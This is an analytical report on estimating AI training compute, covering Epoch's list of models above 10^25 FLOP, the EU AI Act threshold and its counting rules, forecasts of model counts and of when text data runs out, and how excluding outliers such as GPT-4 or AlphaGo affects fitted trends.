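Epoch used benchmark scores and company remarks, along with the two direct methods, to compile a 2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It began by reviewing recent releases from companies with enough chips for such a run, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It then searched benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to find models from lesser-known developers.

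Epoch treated a model as a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three models already known to be above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra). On two Chinese leaderboards, Epoch used a lower bar and considered every model that outscored models just under the threshold, such as Llama 3 70B. It then estimated each candidate's compute separately.

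Epoch had no standard benchmarks for video models, so it compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. People preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had more than enough chips, so Epoch included both models. It found no image generator likely to be above the threshold.

The final list has 33 models. Grouping them by the main evidence Epoch gives shows how few of the figures come from disclosed training details:

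| Main evidence | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's compute figure, or parameters and tokens | 8 | Llama 3.1 405B, Inflection-2 |
| Chips and training time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok-2 |
| Company remarks about cost or relative compute | 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large |
| Benchmark scores, alone or with other clues | 9 | GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra |
| Comparison with the developer's earlier models | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
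| Performance and the developer's resources, with no FLOP figure | 8 | o1, Sora |

Epoch found another 22 models that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. If all of them were above it, the total would be 55. The total could also be lower than 33, because seven of the estimates rest mainly on benchmark scores and six of those are less than five times the threshold. A fivefold error is at the edge of the method's 90% range.

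An earlier Epoch search, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), left even more models unconfirmed. It looked for announcements, in English and 15 other languages, of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. It confirmed 81 models and listed 86 more that might qualify. Neither search could find models that companies had trained but never announced.

### The threshold in the EU AI Act

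Epoch chose 10^25 FLOP because it is a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

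The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that, despite the compute used, its model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, and can require a company to withdraw the model from the market (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

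Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, at nearly four times that amount. Whether GPT-4 exceeds it is less certain. Epoch's estimate is about twice the threshold, but its 90% interval starts at 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just below it.

### How the Commission wants compute estimated

Providers have their own records, so they don't need to infer compute from scores. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the same two direct methods as Epoch, but allow providers to use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. Providers should make a first estimate before the main training run begins, and a notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method.

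The 30% margin leaves some doubt near the threshold. A provider that estimates 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and so doesn't notify the Commission, may have used 1.04 × 10^25. In one worked example, the Commission assumes 50% utilization for a training run on H100s. The same assumption would overestimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B by 45%, so a provider that has measured its utilization should use the measured value.

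A larger difference from outside estimates is in what the total includes. The Act counts cumulative compute, which the European Commission takes to mean all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities:

| Included | Not included |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Testing the finished model |
| Generating non-public synthetic training data, even if later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
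| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

Epoch's compute figures cover only pretraining, with fine-tuning listed separately, so a model can be below 10^25 FLOP in Epoch's database and above it under the Act. This may be true of Reflection's Beam, which used about a third of that amount in pretraining. If the Commission counts the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning the way it counts synthetic data, a utilization of about 11% in that stage would be enough to bring the total past 10^25 FLOP. Reflection reached about 20% in pretraining.

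The rule on distillation has the opposite effect, because it lets a developer train a very large model, use it to teach a smaller one and leave the larger model's training compute out of the smaller one's total. The smaller model could then be highly capable but stay below the threshold, although the Commission could still designate it.

Outside estimates can't settle whether a company has broken the law, because the typical error in imputation alone is far above 30%. They could still give the Commission a reason to ask why a company has not notified it about a model.

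France and Germany pushed to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a revision, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

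### Forecasting how many models will cross a threshold

Regulators need to know how many models a fixed threshold will cover in later years. Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate this number using Epoch's database of notable models, which includes models that are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1 times a year. They assign 30 to 40% of it to training models for release. They divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because many of that year's models were probably still missing from the database.

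Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. Epoch projects that run's compute from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run, which together imply growth of 4.6 times a year. It then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below the largest run's much as it was in the past.

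| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | By when | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | about 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch's span scenarios from disappointing progress to booming investment. The two forecasts are broadly consistent. If Epoch's central estimate grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

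The number of models covered by the AI Act could differ from both forecasts. Kumar and Manning note that the Act doesn't cover models offered only outside the EU, such as some Chinese ones, which would lower the count. Companies that modify existing models could raise the count, but the Commission treats such a company as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did.

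Errors in individual compute estimates partly cancel in these forecasts, because some are too high and others too low. An error shared by all the estimates would matter more. If every model's true compute were 2.2 times lower than recorded, models would reach each threshold about half a year later at Epoch's growth rate. Epoch forecasts that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will roughly double each year, so the count at any given date would be about 30% lower. That effect is still smaller than the difference between Epoch's scenarios.

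Kumar and Manning also forecast that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, instead of a rapidly growing number. To apply this threshold, regulators would need a reliable compute figure for the largest run. In Kumar and Manning's 2023 data, that run is Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch estimated partly from benchmark scores.

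## Why a study of data growth left GPT-4 out and still used it

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts when training a language model will take as much text as people have made public online. The 2024 revision gives a median date of 2028. The forecast relies partly on a trend fitted to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models. The sample excludes GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra because their developers did not report how much data they used. The researchers still estimated both models' dataset sizes from their training compute, in a footnote, to check that the forecast started from a realistic level.

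### How the forecast reaches 2028

The forecast compares the demand for text with the supply. To measure demand, Villalobos and colleagues searched Epoch AI's database for large language models from papers published between 2010 and 2024, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size against date. The fitted slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (95% interval 0.27 to 0.48), which means datasets grew 2.4 times a year (1.9 to 3.0).

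They did not simply extend the fitted line. They started from the largest datasets of 2024, which they put at about 10 trillion tokens, and applied the slope from there:

dataset size in year y = 10 trillion × 10^(0.38 × (y − 2024))

This formula gives more than a quadrillion (10^15) tokens before 2030. The researchers doubted that growth could stay so fast, because it has depended on growth in compute, which chip production, electricity supply and cost may slow. They therefore made a second projection by converting a 2022 forecast of the largest training run's compute to tokens with the compute-optimal rule, D = √(20C/6). The two projections agree closely until about 2030, when the second begins to slow. The final forecast gives them equal weight.

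The supply estimate starts from the number of web pages in Google's index. The researchers inferred that there are about 250 billion from the number of search results for 100 words of known frequency. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each input gives a median of 510 trillion.

Much of this text is of little use for training, so they assumed that only 10 to 40% of it would be usable after duplicates were removed. They then multiplied the total by up to 5, because a model can learn from the same text several times. In a shorter article with the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion. They expect it to reach about 400 trillion by the time demand for data matches it.

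The first projection alone comes close to the published date. Growing from 10 to 400 trillion tokens takes

log10(400/10) / 0.38 = 1.60 / 0.38 = 4.2 years

which leads from early 2024 to 2028. The full forecast has an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

### Slope, starting level and check

A large model could help set the forecast's slope, help set its starting level, or serve as a check on the result. An error in the model's dataset size matters much more for some of these uses than for others.

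Including GPT-4 would have barely changed the slope. Suppose the dates of the 80 models average about 2020 with a standard deviation of three years, which is roughly true of the models in Epoch's current table up to spring 2024. If the researchers had added GPT-4 and got its dataset size wrong by a factor of ten, the slope would have changed by about 0.004 orders of magnitude a year. That would move the date when text runs out by about two weeks.

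The same error in the starting level would move the date by 1/0.38, or 2.6 years. Doubling the starting level moves it by

log10(2) / 0.38 = 0.301 / 0.38 = 0.8 years

The starting level therefore has to be based on models with reliable figures. Villalobos and colleagues cited five. Skywork-13B, XVERSE-65B and Google's PaLM 2 were each trained on an estimated 4 trillion tokens, DBRX, from the software company Databricks, on a reported 12 trillion, and Meta's Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Their starting level of 10 trillion is a round number within that range. The next table shows how long the first projection takes to reach 400 trillion tokens from this and other starting levels.

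| Starting level (trillion tokens) | Basis | Years to 400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Skywork-13B, XVERSE-65B and PaLM 2 | 5.3 |
| 6.5 | GPT-4's unique tokens, from the leak | 4.7 |
| 8.4 | GPT-4's compute and the compute-optimal rule | 4.4 |
| 10 | The study's choice | 4.2 |
| 13 | The study's footnote on GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra | 3.9 |
| 15 | Llama 3 | 3.8 |
| 20 | Twice the study's choice | 3.4 |

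Replacing the study's starting level with any of the GPT-4 figures would shift the projected date by at most half a year. The full forecast would shift even less, because it combines two projections and the starting level affects only one. If both are about equally uncertain, doubling the starting level moves the combined date by about 0.4 years.

The size of the stock matters more than any plausible choice of starting level. Its 90% interval spans a factor of ten, which equals 2.6 years of growth at the fitted rate. The revised estimate of the stock also explains most of the difference between the two versions of the study. In 2022 the researchers estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that models would use all of it by 2024. Later research showed that carefully filtered web text could be better for training than books and papers, which raised their estimate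 fivefold. It also showed that developers could repeat text without much loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Together these changes equal 2.6 to 3.7 years of growth.

### What the footnote checks

The footnote addresses an obvious worry about the starting level. If OpenAI and Google were secretly training on far more text than anyone else, then 10 trillion tokens would be much too low and the forecast date too late. Villalobos and colleagues put the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra at around 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming compute-optimal training, that gives

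√(20 × 5 × 10^25 / 6) = 1.3 × 10^13, or 13 trillion tokens

They concluded that both datasets were probably within the same order of magnitude as the largest ones on their list.

The compute figure fits Gemini Ultra better than GPT-4. It equals the figure *Compute-intensive models* lists for Gemini Ultra, but it is above the top of Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4. Using the compute estimate for GPT-4 instead gives only 8.4 trillion tokens.

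The footnote's 13 trillion tokens also matches the leaked token count for GPT-4, but this is a coincidence. The footnote gives the number of tokens a compute-optimal model would need with Gemini Ultra's estimated compute, while the leak gives the number OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, including repeats. The match doesn't confirm the leak, because the footnote's number is an assumption about a different model.

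Villalobos and colleagues count each token once, so the leaked GPT-4 figure to compare with Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens is about 6.5 trillion unique tokens. But the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens allows for repeats, so the better figure to compare with it is 13 trillion, which includes repeats. The study's first projection compares datasets without repeats to a stock with them. This mismatch made little difference for past models, which were typically trained on their data one to four times.

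None of this overturns the footnote's conclusion, which only requires GPT-4's dataset to be within a factor of ten of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, or between 1.5 and 150 trillion. Under the compute-optimal rule, GPT-4 would be in that range with any training compute from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP, which covers the whole factor of 31 in each direction that Epoch's "Speculative" label allows. The same uncertainty would make GPT-4 a poor starting level for the forecast, since a factor of 31 in compute is a factor of 5.6 in tokens, or about two years of growth in the forecast.

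The check depends more heavily on the assumption that OpenAI and Google trained compute-optimally. With 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer could also train a model with 83 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens, or 1,200 tokens per parameter. Some small models had reached that ratio by then, but the largest models of 2023 probably had not. Villalobos and colleagues note that developers tend to exceed the compute-optimal ratio by less in their largest models, because the extra training costs more.

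The footnote also uses a 2023 model as evidence about the level in 2024. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, GPT-4's 6.5 trillion unique tokens at its release in March 2023 would correspond to about 17 trillion by April 2024, when Meta released Llama 3 with 15 trillion. So if the leak is right, GPT-4 supports a starting level somewhat above 10 trillion.

### GPT-4 in Epoch's current trend

Epoch AI now estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, or 0.57 orders of magnitude, which is above the top of the study's interval. The accompanying table of about 200 models includes GPT-4, with 4.9 trillion words. Epoch calculated that number from the leak and did not have it at the time of the 2024 study. The table has no row for Gemini Ultra, whose dataset size is blank in the database.

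Epoch labels the GPT-4 number as uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, question marks in some of its charts show which records are Speculative, so readers can see GPT-4 next to other models without mistaking its number for a disclosed figure. But a question mark doesn't reduce a model's weight in a fitted line.

Adding GPT-4 can't explain the jump from 2.4 to 3.7 times a year. GPT-4 had the largest dataset in the table from its release until xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, but one model among 200 affects the slope even less than one among 80. The choice of the other models is a more likely cause. Epoch's table contains many small research models from 2015 to 2019 that were trained on a standard collection of under a million words. Later models rarely use so little data, so including the early ones makes the line steeper. We can't test this explanation directly because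 Epoch gives the 3.7 without an interval or a description of the fit.

The table measures some datasets in words and others in tokens, but this has little effect on the slope. Even if all the datasets in the first half of the period were measured in words and all the later ones in tokens, the slope would rise by only about 0.01 orders of magnitude a year. However, a starting level taken from the table could be off by a third of a year's growth.

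The 150 trillion tokens listed for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which appears to be calculated from compute, could be off by much more. An error there would barely affect a slope based on 200 models. But if 150 trillion were the starting level in August 2025 and grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, models would have used up 400 trillion tokens by September 2026.

Data growth of 3.7 times a year would also be hard to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, data would grow 2.2 times a year under the compute-optimal rule, close to the study's figure of 2.4. For data to grow 3.7 times a year with the same growth in compute, the number of tokens per parameter would have to grow 2.7 times a year.

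### The 2028 date at the end of 2026

In the first year after the study, training datasets grew almost exactly as fast as its trend. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and a year later Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B on 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many. Since then, published token counts seem to have stopped rising. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, used 32 trillion. Starting from 10 trillion in early 2024, the study's trend would reach more than 100 trillion by now.

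How much this delays the date depends on whether the pause is real. The table below applies the two growth rates to Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, starting either from its release or from December 2026. The later start assumes that the largest dataset did not grow between those dates.

| Starting point | Growth per year | Reaches 400 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 36 trillion in April 2025 | 2.4 times | Early 2028 |
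| 36 trillion in April 2025 | 3.7 times | Early 2027 |
| 36 trillion in December 2026 | 2.4 times | Autumn 2029 |
| 36 trillion in December 2026 | 3.7 times | Autumn 2028 |

A calculation based on compute gives a similar answer. The study estimates that a compute-optimal model would need the whole stock at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. According to Epoch, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundredth of that. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives spring 2028, and counting from December 2026 gives late 2029.

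Both calculations probably start too low, because the leading companies publish neither number for their newest models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but the company hasn't released a token count. If all of Grok 4's compute went into compute-optimal pretraining, the rule gives 41 trillion tokens. So 2028 is still a reasonable central estimate for a compute-optimal model, and 2029 is about as likely if the published counts are representative.

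Developers could reach the limit sooner by using more tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues considered five times the compute-optimal ratio a reasonable guess, and this would move the date about a year earlier, to 2027. At a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio, they expected models to use the whole stock by 2025. Training a model with Grok 4's compute at that ratio would take about 410 trillion tokens. Qwen3-235B was trained at 80 times the compute-optimal ratio but needed only 36 trillion tokens, because it used about a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute.

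Developers may also lose interest in ever larger datasets. Transformer notes that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that the big companies have put a lot of compute into experiments with training methods. If they get better results that way, demand for text could stay below the trend even without a shortage of text.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted" and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that the world has reached "peak data". These claims are hard to reconcile with the study's 2024 estimate, because the largest published dataset is about an eighth of the effective stock of text in that estimate. They fit the 2022 estimate better, since Llama 3 alone used more than the 10 trillion tokens that the researchers then counted as high-quality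 text.

Even when a training run uses the whole stock, developers can keep training larger models on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring gains equal to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They estimate that progress could continue this way for three to six years, though at a slowing rate. They also expect synthetic text, other kinds of data and more efficient training to make up for the shortage.

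## When it is right to leave a large model out of a trend

There are four good reasons to leave a model out of a trend: its value is missing, someone calculated its value from the relation under study, it is a different kind of model from the rest, or its value is too uncertain for the influence it would have on the fit. Villalobos and colleagues, for example, left GPT-4 out of their trend in data growth because OpenAI had not published the size of the model's dataset. Being far from the trend line isn't a good enough reason by itself, since an unusual model may be an early sign that the trend is changing.

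Whether a reason for leaving out a model applies depends on the question being studied. In 2024 there was no reliable estimate of GPT-4's dataset size, but there was an estimate of its training compute, so Epoch AI used the model that year in an analysis of compute growth.

### Missing values

When a value is missing, researchers can drop the model or fill the gap with an outside estimate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did both in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which studied how far training compute explains scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated compute with the 6ND rule, and for 16 models they used parameter and token estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website about large models. They then repeated the analysis with the other 793.

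In both runs, extra compute accounted for most of the improvement in the best models, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the outside estimates. But the second run is weaker evidence about the leading models because it omits many of them.

### Values calculated from the relation under study

Epoch AI inferred some models' compute from their benchmark scores, and it advises against using those estimates to study how scores depend on compute. A field in the database records how Epoch estimated each model's compute, so users can filter out the ones based on benchmark scores.

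If a model's training compute was inferred from its score, using a curve fitted to other models, then plotting the score against that compute will put the model on or near the curve, whatever the true compute was. Including such points makes the relation look more certain than it is.

Suppose a researcher fits a line to 20 models with known compute, then adds 20 models whose compute is estimated from that line. The new models add no information about the relation, and the slope stays the same because every new point is exactly on the line. But the standard error of the slope, the usual measure of its uncertainty, falls by about half if the new models are spread over the same range of compute.

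The same figures can be used for other questions. Kumar and Manning used Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as the size of the largest training run of 2024. Epoch had imputed that estimate from benchmark scores, but Kumar and Manning were forecasting how many models would pass a compute threshold, so the relation they studied did not involve benchmark scores.

### Models of another kind

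Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out when it fitted a trend to frontier models, which it defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. It considered the two Go-playing programs, which DeepMind described in 2017, atypical of modern machine learning. They were trained with reinforcement learning, and most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data.

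Epoch found that frontier growth had slowed around 2018. Leaving out the two programs, it estimated that compute grew 4.2 times a year after the slowdown (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9), compared with 3.3 times a year when they were included (2.8 to 4.1). Over five years, that difference compounds to more than a factor of three.

The effect of the two programs depends on the shape of the fitted trend. Epoch tried a single straight line, two lines that meet at a break, and two lines with a jump between them:

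| Shape of the trend | Growth with AlphaGo | Growth without AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| One line, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times a year | 5.3 times a year |
| Two lines that meet, after the break | 3.3 times a year | 4.2 times a year |
| Two lines with a jump, after the break | 4.4 times a year | 4.8 times a year |

The single line barely changes because the programs came out near the middle of the period, where high points raise the line without tilting it much. When two lines have to meet near 2018, the same points raise the start of the second line and make it flatter. Allowing a jump between the lines removes much of that effect.

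Epoch compared the shapes using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity. The jump scores best with AlphaGo included, but the two lines that meet score slightly better when it is left out. Using the best shape in each case gives growth of 4.4 times a year with AlphaGo and 4.2 without, so most of the difference disappears.

Epoch also excluded only two programs on this ground. It kept AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play video games, though they too learned through reinforcement learning and were among the largest models of 2019. If the reason for exclusion is the kind of model, they should be excluded as well. Leaving them out would probably raise the growth rate since 2018, because they are high points near the start of that period.

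Epoch AI has since greatly lowered its compute estimates for the AlphaGo programs. An older comparison put GPT-3's compute at 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's, which implies about 2 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20. The new estimates probably include only the updates to the neural network and leave out the simulated games. On these estimates, AlphaGo Zero was the fifth-largest model at its release, with a tenth of the compute of Google's 2016 translation system. Neither program would be an outlier.

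Epoch's reason for the exclusion is also less clear-cut for newer models. Reflection's Beam, for example, may have used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A rule against models that generate much of their own training data could now exclude some leading language models.

### Distilled and reasoning models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. It excludes distilled models because the compute of their final training run doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model they imitate.

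Distillation is a sound reason to leave a model out of a trend, but it is hard to apply because developers often don't say whether a model is distilled. Erdil guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, for example, and Anthropic denied it, so a researcher's decision to exclude the model would have depended on which of them the researcher believed.

Mertens and colleagues dropped ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the study's data don't include the compute these models use while answering. With the ten added back, compute explained as much of the overall variation in scores as before. The researchers attributed less of the progress at the frontier to compute, but it remained the largest factor.

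### Rules for outliers

Some researchers use a numerical rule to decide which models to leave out. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. They calculated a Z-score for each model, which is the number of standard deviations between the logarithm of its training compute and the average for models published within a year and a half of it.

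"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" excludes models with a Z-score below −2. This removes five systems, often from unusual areas such as poker or hide-and-seek. From 2016 on, the paper puts models with a score above 0.76 in a separate "large-scale" group with its own trend. It keeps these models because the study was meant to include the most compute-intensive ones.

The cutoff of 0.76 is low for an outlier rule. In a normal distribution, about 22% of values are above it, compared with 2% below −2. In the study's data, 20 of the 83 models from 2016 to 2022 (24%) were above it. A single normally distributed group would give about the same share, so the count isn't evidence that large-scale models form a separate group. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident in the distinction between large-scale and other models.

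They had also decided by eye which models looked unusual and then chosen cutoffs to match. To see how much this mattered, they tried other values. Lowering the upper cutoff to 0.54 raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 but lengthened their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The other models' doubling time rose from 6.0 to 6.7 months.

Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting a trend to record-setters, meaning models that used more compute than any before them, because they expect outliers to dominate it. One extreme model can also stop later ones from counting as records. There were seven record-setters from 2016 to 2022, but leaving out the two AlphaGo programs raises the count to nine, because some smaller models then become records.

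The effect on the growth rate is less clear because the paper gives two doubling times with AlphaGo included, 8.5 months in its table and a year in its text. Without AlphaGo, the table gives 7.5 months.

AlphaGo Zero's high compute figure also helps explain a disagreement between two earlier studies. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown almost 12 times a year. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, and argued that growth had stalled. The high figure made growth look faster in the first study, because AlphaGo Zero came near the end of the period it covered, and slower in the second, because Lyzhov used AlphaGo Zero as the baseline for GPT-3. With Epoch's current figure for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and the apparent stall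 disappears.

### How much one model can change a slope

A model with an uncertain value does little harm if it has little influence on the fit. That influence can be calculated. Suppose a researcher has fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute for n models and then adds one more. The slope changes by

(x − mean) × r / [Sxx × (1 + h)]

- x is the new model's release date, in years.
- The mean is the average release date of the n models already in the fit.
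- r is the residual, the vertical distance from the line fitted without the new model to the new point, in orders of magnitude.
- Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between each of the n release dates and their mean.
- h is 1/n + (x − mean)²/Sxx, which is larger when the new date is far from the others.

The slope change is proportional to r, so the same formula gives the effect of an error in the model's value. A threefold error is log10(3), or 0.48 orders of magnitude. Here is its effect in two invented samples where growth is 4.2 times a year:

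| | 80 models over many years | Ten recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of release dates | 4 years | 1 year |
| Sxx | 80 × 4² = 1,280 | 10 × 1² = 10 |
| New model's date minus the mean | 5 years | 1.5 years |
| h | 0.032 | 0.325 |
| Change in slope, orders of magnitude a year | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Growth after the error | 4.22 times a year | 4.8 times a year |

The error is negligible in the larger sample, but in the smaller one it would raise a forecast five years ahead by a factor of almost 1.9.

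Even in the smaller sample, a threefold error may not justify leaving the model out. If the other models typically lie within a factor of three of the line, the slope already has a standard error of about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and the error in the new model would change the slope by only about a third of that. An error of a factor of 31, the limit of Epoch's "Speculative" label, would change the slope by 0.17, raising growth from 4.2 to 6.2 times a year, so it would be reasonable to leave the model out of a sample that small.

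The 90% interval for GPT-4's training compute extends a factor of two to three on each side of the estimate. That is accurate enough for a trend based on dozens of models, but a trend fitted to only a few can depend heavily on GPT-4. Epoch's table lists 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1, 1.9 × 10^21 for GPT-2 and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. In a trend line fitted to these three models, compute grows by a factor of 120 a year and reaches about 3 × 10^29 FLOP by GPT-4's release. Adding GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP lowers the growth rate to a factor of 15 a year.

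Epoch AI fitted a trend to five flagship GPT models and found growth of 10.9 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.0 to 62.6. It preferred its estimate of 5.3 times a year, which was based on all of OpenAI's top models.

Comparing only two models gives each of them even more influence on the result. Mertens and colleagues explain the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 partly by a 5,000-fold increase in compute. They put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10^27) FLOP, which is eight times Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

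In the analysis, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models, while the expected rise from the extra compute alone is 2.9. If GPT-4.5 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead, compute would have increased about 630-fold and the expected rise would be 2.2, so compute would explain most of the improvement but not all of it.

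The lower figure would also make GPT-4.5 look more efficient. Mertens and colleagues found that it used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models, but overestimating its compute would also make it look inefficient.

Small models can also strongly influence a trend, because influence depends on distance from the average. *Abra* (2026) estimates that image-generating models need about 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. The researchers repeated the fit, leaving out one model at a time. Only leaving out Abra-60M, probably one of the smallest models, changed the result much.

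Another option is to keep a model whose compute is uncertain and include that uncertainty in the fit. Sevilla and colleagues refitted their trends on 1,000 random resamples of the models, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two. The same method would work for less certain estimates, such as GPT-4's, with a wider range, but only if the range is realistic and the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

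### The largest models are often the missing ones

Omitting one model rarely changes a trend much, but omitting several can if the missing models are alike. The companies that train the largest models often publish the least about them. If the missing models are recent and unusually large, the fitted growth rate will be too low.

Multiplying both r and h in the influence formula by m gives the combined effect of m similar models. If the sample of 80 is missing ten models that were released five years after the mean date and lie ten times above the line, including them would raise growth from 4.2 to 4.5 times a year. If the sample of ten recent models is missing just five models that lie ten times above the line, at the date used in the table, including them would raise growth to 8.1 times a year.

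Sevilla and colleagues list undisclosed large models as one possible reason why compute for the largest models seemed to grow more slowly from 2016 to 2022. The others are a chip shortage, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, and limited budgets. A fitted line can't show which of these explanations is right.

The same problem affects current trends. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5 times a year. If the largest run had grown at that rate since Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would now have reached nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 is still the largest known run, at about a tenth of that. Either growth has slowed or companies have not disclosed their largest runs.

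Epoch AI's database also misses many smaller models, because Epoch tries to record only notable ones. Epoch says the number of published models above 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times its projections. These omissions make the trend line too high, but they distort its slope only if the share of missing models changes from year to year. Sevilla and colleagues expect the share to change over long periods, because minor papers from decades ago are harder to find than recent ones.

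Researchers can test how much such gaps matter by changing their assumptions. Kumar and Manning assume that about 90% of the compute for released models goes to those within a factor of ten of the largest. Because the database misses many smaller models, they also tried giving smaller models a larger share of the compute. This adjustment doesn't correct for large models that companies have kept secret.

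### Checking a trend against GPT-4

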